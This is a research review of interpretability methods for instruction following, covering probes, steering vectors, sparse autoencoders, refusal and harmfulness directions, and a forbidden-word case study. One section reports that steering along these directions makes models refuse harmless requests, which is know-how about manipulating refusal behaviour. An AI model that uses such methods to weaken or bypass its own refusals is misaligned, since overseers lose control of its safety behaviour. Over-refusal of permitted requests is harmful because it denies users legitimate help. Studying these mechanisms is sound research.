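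The states before the response are the same whether a five-word or a 20-word sentence follows, because the state at each position cannot depend on later text. If a prompt appears equally often with each kind of response, no probe can predict the label from those states with more than 50% accuracy. The experiment would have given this result even if the models planned every answer in detail, so it does not contradict the findings of Heo and colleagues.

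The experiment also provides little evidence that models monitor their own answers. The high accuracy within the response shows that activations differ between texts that fit the request and texts that do not. But the models were reading these texts rather than writing them, so the experiment cannot show whether they use that difference to make their own answers fit the request. Accuracy may peak at the final token only because a text is easier to judge after seeing all of it.

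To establish when the signal appears, researchers need the model's own answers and activations from before and after each answer. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses this design to detect invented facts in answers to questions that mix Hindi and English. It takes activations at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the model's answer.

Even a perfect probe can't always predict the outcome in advance, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model keeps the rule 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. A probe that gave these probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.80. A moderate AUROC for a probe applied before the model answers may therefore be close to the best possible.

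### Predicting success in 2026

More recent work supports the claim that activations contain information about success before the answer begins, though most of it concerns correct answers and not rules. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on the last few tokens before the model's reply to math and programming problems. They compared these with a classifier that saw only the words of the problem. The table shows some of the AUROC scores:

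| Model and problems | What counts as success | Success rate | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, math | a single answer is right | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, little reasoning, math | most common of five answers is right | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, much reasoning, math | most common of five answers is right | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | any of five answers works | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 |

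The probes usually did better than the words alone, but they had no advantage on some programming problems. Prediction also became harder as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. Part of the reason may be that the outcome then depends more on steps the model has not yet taken. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest instead that the information is still there but in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A small neural network reached 0.76 when the model reasoned at length, which supports their view. But the network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting how often the model would succeed on problems from a math competition.

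The activations also contained a good estimate of how hard people find these problems. The estimate's correlation with the real difficulty was 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. A probe for success could therefore rely partly on how hard a problem looks. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on math also works on code, so their results do not show whether there is a general signal of coming success.

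A probe can also read the activations after the model starts reasoning but before it answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with a model that passes its internal state through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens, a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. However, only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, and a language model trained to judge the visible text predicted correctness better across questions, so at least some of the information was available without looking inside the model.

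### When a readable instruction affects what a model does

*Confidence Without Cause* and the other studies of success test whether activations predict an outcome, while research on robots tests whether a model that clearly represents an instruction will act on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave robot-control models a familiar scene but asked for a different object, such as barbecue sauce instead of tomato sauce. In simulation, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, even though a linear probe could identify the requested object almost perfectly in the two models they probed.

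The probe read the average state of the instruction's own tokens. Those tokens name the object, so the probe could succeed by recognizing the name. Its success shows that the instruction was in the input in a readable form, but says little about whether the model had connected the name to the object on the table. The result is therefore weak evidence of a gap between knowing and doing.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, tested whether a probe could find the instruction where the model needs it, in the states for small patches of the camera image. The probe had to tell from each patch's state whether that patch showed the requested object. In a model that often ignored instructions, its average accuracy over all layers was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. After training that taught the model to follow instructions, it was 77.5%. The model also tended to succeed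 more often on instructions with higher probe accuracy. The location where a probe can detect an instruction can therefore matter more than whether the instruction is detectable anywhere in the model.

Ji and colleagues then trained models to make the requested object easier to read from the image patches. In one model, this raised the success rate on changed instructions from 5.1% to 65.1%. The training altered the whole model, so this alone does not show that the readable information caused the improvement. But they also raised success on a subset of tasks from 3.8% to 53.0% without retraining the model, by amplifying the part of the activations that changes with the instruction. Their explanation is that the original model has a habit learned in training, and the instruction's effect is usually too weak to override it.

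Amplifying information that a probe can read does not always change a model's behavior. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could easily read from a representation how settled an agent was on its next action. Editing that representation did not reliably change what the agent did, whereas inserting a suggested action into its written reasoning had a strong effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest which parts of a model might matter, and then testing those parts by intervening on them.

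A language model that breaks the Paris rule could resemble Ji and colleagues' robots. If so, a probe would have to measure the strength of the ban relative to the model's tendency to say "Paris" in order to predict violations. The robot experiments support this only indirectly, because they involved choosing between visible objects and required amplifying the instruction's signal about 32 times.

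## Directions and subspaces computed from prompt pairs

A difference direction is the average activation in runs with a rule minus the average in matching runs without it. Unlike a probe, it needs no training. Researchers can test whether the direction affects what the model does by adding it to the activations in a new run, which is called steering.

Suppose there are N pairs of prompts. Let h⁺ be an activation when the prompt contains the rule and h⁻ the matching activation when it doesn't, usually at the last token of the prompt. Then:

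v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

u = v / |v|

steered activation = h + c · u

Here |v| is the length of v, so u is the same direction with length 1, and c sets the strength of the push. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example:

| | Without the rule | With the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Pair 2 | (1, 2) | (5, 5) | (4, 3) |
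| Average | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (3, 4) |

The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The average state with the rule lies 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4 units along u. A new prompt without the rule produces the state (0, 3), which lies 2.4 units along u. Steering with c = 4 moves this state to (2.4, 6.2), which lies 6.4 units along u, the same distance as the average state with the rule.

Suppose, however, that only the first number depends on the rule, while the second depends on the length of the prompt. Prompts with the rule are longer, so the difference direction, (3, 4), points more toward length than toward the rule. Using more pairs would not help, because averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair, and every prompt with the rule is longer than its partner. Adding a neutral sentence of equal length to the prompts without the rule would change the average difference to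 (3, 0). In a real model, nobody knows in advance what each number depends on. Steering with (3, 4) might also still work, because it includes the part that depends on the rule.

### Format, length and word rules

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used this method on four models of up to 9 billion parameters, with rules that a program can check. They paired requests, such as one for facts about Lionel Messi, with the same requests plus a rule, such as answering in JSON. They added the resulting direction at one layer and at every token. For format rules, they chose c as in the example above, so that each state ended up as far along u as the average state with the rule.

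When the prompt didn't mention the rule, about 10% of the answers happened to satisfy it, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt contained the rule, the four models already followed it 60% to 90% of the time, and steering clearly helped two of them. Steering along the direction therefore has much less effect than writing the rule in the prompt.

Stolfo and colleagues computed a direction from requests for brief answers. As c increased, one movie plot shrank from 324 words to 81 and then to 23. The same direction helped a model stay within limits of one to five sentences when the prompt stated the limit. But it only makes answers shorter in general and doesn't encode a particular limit. A similar problem arose with a rule to end the answer with a given sentence. That sentence differed from prompt to prompt, so averaging probably removed it from the direction.

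Bans on words gave the clearest example of an unintended difference. Directions computed from prompts with and without "do not use this word" made the forbidden word more likely. Only the prompts with the ban mention the word, and this mention evidently made up most of the difference. This fits Ramnauth and Scassellati's finding that a ban on mentioning a white bear makes white bears much easier to detect in the activations. The effect of the instruction to avoid the word may also depend on later layers attending to the rule's tokens, which a prompt without the rule doesn't contain.

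To keep a model from using a forbidden word, Stolfo and colleagues computed a direction from requests to include the word and subtracted it. This made the word much rarer, whether or not the prompt contained a ban. In one case, a model had used "steps" despite an instruction not to use "step", and steering removed it. Subtracting a word's direction should make that word less likely under any prompt, so the method's success is little evidence of how a model obeys a ban.

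The directions for languages also seem to represent more than the rule to answer in that language. Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it favors. The German words "die" and "im" were among the tokens favored by the direction for German, "Islam" and "Pakistan" among those for Urdu, and "Indian" and "India" among those for Hindi. They treat such tokens as a first sign that the directions capture the instructions. The tokens are related to the instructions, but a direction that favors "Pakistan" partly represents a topic that people associate with Urdu.

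Directions from the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 also improved the base versions, and in the 2-billion-parameter model they worked better than the base version's own directions. Davidson and colleagues found similar results when they moved function vectors between models in the same way.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A difference direction is a single list of numbers, and it is hard to tell what has gone into it. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, tried to split the difference between prompts with and without an instruction into recognizable concepts. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that approximate an activation by adding up a few vectors from a long list:

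a = σ(h · W_enc + b_enc)

h ≈ a · W_dec + b_dec

The matrices W and the constants b come from training, and σ sets weak values to zero. Each entry of a is a feature. For any given activation, most features are zero, and each of the others gives the strength of one vector, its row of W_dec. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B turns the 4,096 numbers of an activation into about 32,000 features. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept, such as the French language, and they interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

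For each instruction, SAIF uses 800 pairs of prompts and scores feature j by

C_j = share of pairs in which feature j is off without the instruction and on with it

It then takes the 15 highest-scoring features, multiplies each feature's vector by that feature's average strength, and adds the results to the activation. The instructions ask for a translation, a summary or a certain keyword. The researchers wrote each instruction in six ways, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, because directions from a single wording barely worked for other wordings of the same request.

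In the test with translation into French, the highest-scoring feature clearly related to translation but had no effect by itself. Success rates stayed near zero with fewer than five features, peaked with 15, and fell as more were added, up to 30. With 15 features, another language model judged that about 25% of the outputs followed the instruction fully and about 70% followed it at least loosely. The paper concludes that an instruction consists of several concepts.

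This is consistent with the success of single directions, because the 15 vectors have fixed strengths and their sum is also one direction. However, an instruction doesn't correspond to a single autoencoder feature. The best set also contained features that seem unrelated to translation, including one that favors names from program code.

A bigger concern is that the method worked well only at the last layer. Loose success fell from 64% there to 33% one layer earlier, and steering at still earlier layers mostly produced repetitive text. A vector added after the last layer can only change the scores of the next token, and these features raise the scores of words such as "French" and "Paris". One loose success was English text introduced as a French translation. The features respond to the instruction, but these results are weak evidence that the model uses them to follow it.

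### A trained direction for trusting the context

The difference-direction method and SAIF both select whatever changes with the instruction, then check its effect on the answer. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, searched directly for a direction that changes the answer. Each of their prompts contains a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and a question about it. One prompt in each pair tells the model to ignore the context, which makes "Paris" the right answer, and the other tells it to listen only to the context, which makes "London" the right answer. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples so that it could reliably follow both instructions.

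Patching the output of the attention heads at the last token narrowed the search to layers 12 to 16, where it switched the model from one source of information to the other. The answer from the context did not become likely until after layer 24, so the earlier layers probably pass on the choice of source and not the answer itself.

The next step builds on distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction by patching. Let u again be a direction of length 1. The patch replaces only the part of the base prompt's state that lies along u:

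h_patched = h_base + (u · h_source − u · h_base) · u

In the two-dimensional example, copying the part along (0.6, 0.8) from the state (4, 5) into the state (0, 3) again gives (2.4, 6.2). The model then continues from the patched state, and training adjusts u, but not the model, to minimize

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(source prompt's answer, given the base prompt and the patch)

The result is a one-dimensional subspace, the line of all multiples of u. For a subspace with more dimensions, the same formula replaces the part along each of several perpendicular directions.

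Minder and colleagues trained u at layer 16. They removed the instruction from the prompts and set the component along u to 6 for trusting the context or −6 for ignoring it. The model gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. Setting one number at one layer can therefore reproduce most of the instruction's effect.

The same direction also worked in other versions of the model. In the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained on this task, it reached 73% without examples in the prompt, much better than the written instruction. In the base model, it beat the written instruction when the prompt contained ten examples but failed completely without examples. It had relatively little effect in a base model trained on the task. Repeating the search in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B produced directions that also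 carried over to other versions of the same model.

A search for the direction that best changes the answer may overfit and find one that the model doesn't normally use. The transfer between versions of the model makes this less likely, but the versions share most of their weights, so they aren't independent tests. Minder and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.908 between how well a version did the task and how distinct its values along u were for the two instructions. This correlation is across versions, so it doesn't show that a weak value along u causes a particular wrong answer. The task also gives the model two complete answers to choose between, while a ban on "Paris" rules out one answer without supplying another.

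### Harm, refusal and moral judgment

These early studies showed that one direction can change a model's behavior. More recent work has focused on what such a direction represents, often using refusals. Most requests that chat models refuse are harmful, so the difference between refused and accepted requests mixes refusal with harmfulness.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared the activations for these requests with those for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, regardless of whether the model refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's message, they grouped by whether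 the model refused.

Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, but steering along either made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the directions' effects, they added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

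A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out in an online discussion that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The research team agreed that the refusal direction may mainly produce words that models use in refusals rather than a decision to decline. If so, the direction is named for its usual effect, and it partly encodes vocabulary. The distinction between harmfulness and refusal would still hold, and *HARC* (2026) uses it in a training method that couples the two directions to make models safer.

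*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) examines which information refusal depends on. It uses 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. For example, one request in a pair might ask for help embezzling from an employer and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly. The pairs are matched but not minimal, since several words differ.

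The main experiment, in OLMo-3-7B, copied states between the two requests but restricted each patch to a few directions that represent moral content. It then measured movement along two other directions. One separates requests that the model refuses from those it accepts, and the other separates states before disapproving and approving moral judgments. The transfer is

transfer = effect of the restricted patch / effect of the full patch

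| Moral directions in the patch | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off after three. Patching a single harmfulness direction, taken at the end of the request as in Zhao and colleagues, had an effect on refusal of 0.33, close to that plateau. Random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a perception of harm and does not depend on most of the moral information the same model uses for judgment.

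The leveling off supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. A transfer of 0.33 leaves two thirds of the full patch's effect on refusal unexplained, so refusal must depend on much besides this one direction. The sample is also small, and in a summary of the same contrast, the estimated difference between judgment and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests, so movement along its refusal direction may be weak evidence about its actual replies.

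In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the transfer was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment. Patching only the harm direction gave 0.59 for refusal. Refusal in this model seems to draw on moral content broadly. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but 19 pairs were too few for a firm conclusion. A direction or subspace that explains a behavior in one model may therefore explain it poorly in another of similar size.

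Reblitz-Richardson also tried the test with the added question about harm. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of the replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a second test that gave the harm direction and a random direction the same length. The evidence that the harm direction changes a model's judgment is much stronger for Qwen2.5-14B than for Llama-3.1-8B.

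Directions can also resemble each other because of how researchers compute them. In GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 at the end of the request. The paper acknowledges that this result is close to a tautology because the two directions were computed from overlapping sets of prompts, so it is not strong evidence that refusal depends on harm. During the model's written reasoning, the similarity was 0.49.

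### Different directions with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that successful steering cannot identify one direction as the one that matters. For small changes, the effect of steering on the logits is roughly linear:

change in logits ≈ c · J · v

Each entry of the matrix J is the rate at which one logit changes with one number in the activation. If some vector n has no effect, so that J · n = 0, then J · (v + n) = J · v. Steering with v plus any multiple of n therefore gives the same output as steering with v.

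In the two-dimensional example, suppose later layers don't use the second number, which responds to prompt length. Steering with (3, 4), (3, 0) or even (3, −50) would then have the same effect, so good steering results wouldn't show that prompt length accounts for most of the direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested difference directions for five traits, including formality, politeness and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a difference direction changed the measured trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also compared each difference direction with the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two directions were partly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

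These tests compare one steered output with another, so two vectors that both do very little will give similar results. The matrix J differs between prompts, so a vector with no effect on one prompt can affect the next. The experiments therefore don't prove that entirely different directions are interchangeable on every prompt. Still, a change in behavior shows only that some part of a direction is effective. Other parts may do nothing, and the model may not normally use the direction. This applies to distributed alignment search as well as to averages.

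The paper calls for constraints beyond behavioral tests. Requiring a direction to work with many wordings and datasets helps, because it rules out vectors that work only for particular prompts. Minder and colleagues tested their direction on arithmetic problems and on questions that need an extra step of reasoning. But this requirement can't remove a part of the direction that has no effect on any of the prompts, and Venkatesh and Kurapath found similar equivalences across varied sets of prompts.

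### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Researchers often train a probe and then steer with its weights. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this is a good idea, using a family of directions that runs from a good probe to the plain difference direction:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts, such as true and false answers. The matrix Σ describes how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along Δ, and when λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each group.

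Suppose that Δ is (3, 4) and that, within each group, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 16. With λ = 0, the direction is (3/1, 4/16) = (3, 0.25). A probe should give little weight to the second number because it is noisy, even though the groups differ more in it. But if later layers respond to that number, a steering vector that leaves it out will lose much of its effect.

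Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering usually increases every effect, so they set each direction's strength to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference direction. The directions that steered best were always closer to the difference direction. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the difference direction's steering effect.

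The two optima differed in the expected way in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For sentiment, though, the best probe steered about as well as the difference direction, and directions between the two were 27% to 56% more effective than the difference direction. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering, so it came largely from using different kinds of text for each.

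They also transferred directions from one model family to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over guessing, while difference directions kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect and usually lost more than the probes. So even if a probe works in two models, it may not be possible to steer both in the same way.

None of these tests involved rules, but the lesson probably applies to rules too. Heo and colleagues steered with a direction from a compliance probe, which may partly explain the small effect. The remedy is to compute the difference direction as well and compare the two directions at steering strengths that cause equal side effects.

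### Directions that encode the answer

To find out why a model fails, a researcher might subtract its average activation in failed runs from that in successful ones. This is risky if the successes and failures have different correct answers. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied an extreme case by asking Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model almost always answered "entailment", so it was right on nearly all the statements that follow and wrong on all 4,957 contradictions. The difference between its successes and failures is therefore also the difference between entailment and contradiction questions.

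Yuan and Vlachos steered the model with this difference in a late layer. Accuracy rose to 100% on the types of question that the model had failed. On 500 questions of the types that it could already answer, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of them.

Other tests also indicate that the direction pushed the model toward a word and did not improve its logic. On three other sets of reasoning problems, adding a constant to the logit of the desired label gave the same accuracy as steering. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Steering only during the reasoning had no effect, while steering only at the label had the full effect.

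The harm may depend on the strength of steering. The fall to 40.4% occurred at a strength of 1.5. The paper states that no strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the other answers, but its table lists 100% accuracy on the original data for strengths between 0.25 and 1. If the table is right, the model could already distinguish the two kinds of question, and weak steering usefully biased it toward answering "contradiction" where appropriate.

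Yuan and Vlachos suggest keeping the label out of the direction by balancing the labels among the successes and failures, removing the part of the direction that lies along the difference between the labels' output weights, or swapping the labels in some of the prompts. Balancing is impossible in their main example, because the model never got a contradiction right. Replacing the average difference with the main direction of variation did not help, since accuracy on the questions that the model had previously answered correctly still fell, to 44.2%. Their two checks are easier to apply, though they can expose a bad direction without producing a better one. The first is to steer the model on questions it already answers correctly, and the second is to compare steering with adding a constant to the label's logit.

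A compliance direction for the Paris rule would have the same problem. The answers can't be balanced within this one rule, because answering "Paris" is what breaks it, but they can be balanced across many bans. Answering "Paris" breaks a ban on "Paris" but follows a ban on "London", so a researcher can choose runs in which each word appears equally often as a violation and as a permitted answer. The effect of the words would then largely cancel out of the average difference, but that difference could still reflect how likely the model was to give the forbidden answer without the rule.

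## A forbidden word: the same rule kept and broken

A ban on the word "Paris" is hardest to follow when "Paris" is the answer the model would otherwise give. Rana measured this effect across thousands of questions, then compared what happens inside the model when it follows the ban and when it breaks it. The study appeared in January 2026, and a revised version in November corrected several of its main findings.

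### The pull toward the forbidden word

The study uses 2,500 questions, each with one expected answer, called the target. Some are idioms to complete, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___". Others ask for facts, such as the largest planet in the solar system, or for common knowledge, such as what scissors do to paper. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each question with and without the instruction "Do not use the word X", where X is the target. Two probabilities describe the result:

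P0 = probability of the target without the rule

P1 = probability of the target with the rule

Both include variants in capitalization, spacing and punctuation, such as "PARIS".

Rana sampled 16 answers to each question with the rule in the prompt, 40,000 in all, and fitted a curve to the violations:

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 · P0))

For a target with a P0 of 0.5, the exponent is 2.95 − 1.38 = 1.57. Since exp(1.57) is about 4.8, the predicted violation rate is 1 / 5.8, or 17%. The predicted rate rises from 5% at a P0 of 0 to 45% at a P0 of 1, close to the observed rates of 5% for low P0 and 44% for high P0. Even when the model would almost certainly give the target without the rule, it follows the rule more than half the time.

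The middle of the curve is based on much less data than the ends. In the January version, 2,109 of the 2,500 questions had a P0 below 0.2 or of at least 0.8. Between those values, the violation rate was almost flat, at 20% to 21%. The evidence that violations are more common at high P0 is strong, but the curve's smooth rise through the middle comes mostly from the formula.

Larger models show a similar pattern. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the question correctly without "not", it repeated that answer 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did so 52% and 40% of the time. The six open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. These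 questions are odd, though, and a model might reasonably read "not" as a mistake, which is harder to do with an explicit ban.

Counting violations also takes more than searching for the forbidden word. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested a rule against using a certain letter. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures, 443 were refusals in which the letter appeared only because the model was explaining why the task was infeasible. One-word answers leave little room for such explanations, so this is a smaller problem for Rana than for studies of longer texts.

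### Questions with the same P0

High-P0 questions are more common among failures than successes, so Rana compares the two within groups of similar P0. The rule lowered the target's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes (95% interval 0.61 to 0.65).

That sounds like a discovery about how the rule fails, but much of it follows from the definition of failure. Suppose 200 questions all have a P0 of 0.9. The rule lowers the target's probability to 0.05 for half of them and only to 0.85 for the other half, and the model answers each question once. On average this gives 5 + 85 = 90 failures and 110 successes:

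| | Average P1 | P0 − P1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Successes | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The gap is 0.65, almost the same as the study's 0.63, and the example assumes nothing about why the rule works on some questions and not on others. If P1 had been 0.45 for every question, the model would have failed just as often, but the gap would have been zero. The study's gap shows that the rule's effect is very uneven, nearly eliminating some targets and hardly affecting others that started with a similar probability.

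Part of this unevenness could come from grouping by probability. The highest group in the January version ran from 0.8 to 1. If there were only one rival answer, a rule that always lowers the target's logit by 4 would reduce a probability of 0.8 to 0.07, but a probability of 0.999 only to 0.95. Grouping by logit would separate such cases.

The results at low P0 are harder to explain this way. In the cases that failed there, the rule raised the target's probability on average, which a constant downward push could not do.

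### The last six layers

Rana used the logit lens to see where failures and successes diverge. This method multiplies the state after a given layer by the matrix that normally follows the last layer, which gives a prediction of the next word as if the remaining layers did nothing. Failures and successes diverged in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28.

The two groups have to diverge by the end, since one produces the target and the other doesn't. They may also differ earlier in a way that the lens cannot read. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) found practically no effect on the candidate answers in the first 15 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggested that the lens may be unreliable in larger models.

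The next step was to split the last layer's effect on the target's logit into its two parts:

| Layer 27 | Feed-forward block | Attention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | +12.4 | −0.8 | +11.6 |
| Successes | +9.7 | −1.2 | +8.5 |

Attention pushes against the forbidden word in both groups, slightly less in failures. The feed-forward block pushes toward it and accounts for 2.7 of the 3.1-logit difference between the sums. If nothing else differed, 3.1 logits would multiply the forbidden word's odds against a rival by about 22.

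But the same block also changes the logits of competing words. If it adds 9.7 to a word's logit and the model still doesn't output that word, another word must have gained about as much or already been well ahead. The figures would be easier to interpret as differences between the target and the word the model output instead, and if each were compared with a run of the same question without the rule. If the block adds about 12 to "Paris" whether or not the prompt contains the ban, it is only supplying the usual answer, and the failure is in whatever should have counteracted it.

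Rana also patched activations on 250 questions, at the position where the answer begins. Patching states from the run without the rule into the run with it brought the target back, and the reverse patch suppressed it. Both effects first appeared in the late layers again. Where they first appear is the informative result, because patching after the final layer reproduces the other run's prediction by construction. Patching the whole state cannot show whether attention or the feed-forward blocks are responsible, or why the rule fails on some prompts.

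Mann and colleagues found the important steps in earlier layers. When they disabled attention heads one at a time, the heads that most suppressed a forbidden word were in layers 8 to 13, and those that most promoted it were in layers 12 to 17. The two studies may not conflict. Disabling a head also removes its influence on every later layer, while splitting up the final logit counts only each part's direct contribution, which is usually largest near the final layer.

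### A sign that is just as common in successes

The January version attributed most failures to priming, in which naming the forbidden word makes the model more likely to produce it. The evidence came mainly from attention. For "Complete the idiom: By the ___", the model gave the word "book" in the rule a weight of 0.30 and the words "Do not" a weight of 0.11, and then produced "book". A failure counted as priming if the forbidden word received more attention than the negation, or if the rule raised the target's probability. Of the 504 failures, 441 (87.5%) met this definition.

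It hadn't checked how often the same thing happens when the model follows the rule. According to the November version, the forbidden word receives more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. A rise in the forbidden word's probability is rarer but more informative, since it occurs in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

To see what these percentages mean for prediction, suppose the model fails on 500 of 2,500 questions, about as many as in the January version:

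| What we observe | Failures | Successes | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |
| More attention to the word than to "Do not" | 450 | 1,860 | 19% |
| The rule raises the word's probability | 135 | 260 | 34% |

Knowing about the attention barely changes the estimate, while knowing about the probability raises it from 20% to 34%. The probability sign isn't independent of the outcome either, because a higher P1 makes a violation more likely by definition. This sign is also absent from 73% of failures, so in most failures the rule lowers the word's probability too little or not at all.

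Attention to the forbidden word may well be common when the model follows the rule, because a head that attends to the word may be suppressing it. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the ten heads that most suppressed a forbidden answer gave the word an average of 20% of their attention, compared with 0.9% for other heads.

Evidence that the model represents the forbidden word has the same problem. Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded every answer that broke the ban, so their probes detected forbidden concepts only in runs that followed it. Attention to the concept, averaged over all heads, was also about the same whether the prompt banned that concept or an unrelated one. But a few heads in the middle layers responded more to a ban than to a request to include the concept. It might be worth comparing such heads between runs that broke the ban and runs that followed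 it, since an average over all heads can't isolate them.

### What the revision corrected

The relation between P0 and violations survived the revision, as did the importance of the late layers. Much of the rest changed:

| | January version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | explains 87.5% of failures | its attention sign is as common in successes |
| Attention in layer 27 | opposes the target more in failures (−0.132 against −0.048) | opposes it less in failures (−0.8 against −1.2) |
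| Feed-forward block in layer 27 | push is four times as strong in failures | push is 28% stronger in failures |
| Patching states from runs without the rule | lowers the target's probability before layer 23 and raises it by at most 0.07 afterwards | late layers carry the rule's effect in both directions |
| Violations at low and high P0 | 9.1% and 46.3% | 5% and 44% |

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the patching error. The January experiment used questions with a P0 of at least 0.8, on which the model broke the rule about 46% of the time. The rule had therefore lowered the target's probability by roughly 0.34 or more. A correct patch after the last layer must restore all of that, but the measured rise was only 0.07. The January version presented the curve as evidence of a "causal crossover" at layer 23, where late layers override the rule. Checking the end of the curve, where the correct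 value is known in advance, takes little effort and should come before interpreting the middle.

The change in the layer-27 results probably has to do with units. The January figures are all below 0.4 and look like changes in probability, so the fourfold difference may partly reflect how close the target already was to being chosen.

Based on the priming result, the January version recommended that users avoid naming the forbidden word. It called this its strongest finding, but had not tested any other wording. The November version still finds that naming a word can prime the model, but describes most failures as "suppression that never takes hold in the final layers". To separate the effects of naming a word and banning it, a study would also need prompts that mention the word without forbidding it.

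### Naming the forbidden words in Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word without using a list of related words, and someone else has to guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two models play it with 194 Italian cards. The rules also excluded words with the same root as a forbidden one. This is the share of valid descriptions from Gemma-3-4B under each condition:

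| Condition | Valid descriptions |
|---|---|
| No mention of the forbidden words | 34.0% |
| Prompt lists the forbidden words | 91.2% |
| Program blocks the words during generation | 96.4% to 98.5% |
| Steering away from the words' internal features | 55.7% |

The second row is much better than the first, but it should be worse if naming a word mainly primed the model to say it. Leaving the words out of the prompt would therefore generally be a mistake here. Naming them may still prime the model on particular cards, and a prompt that described the forbidden words without naming them might do better still.

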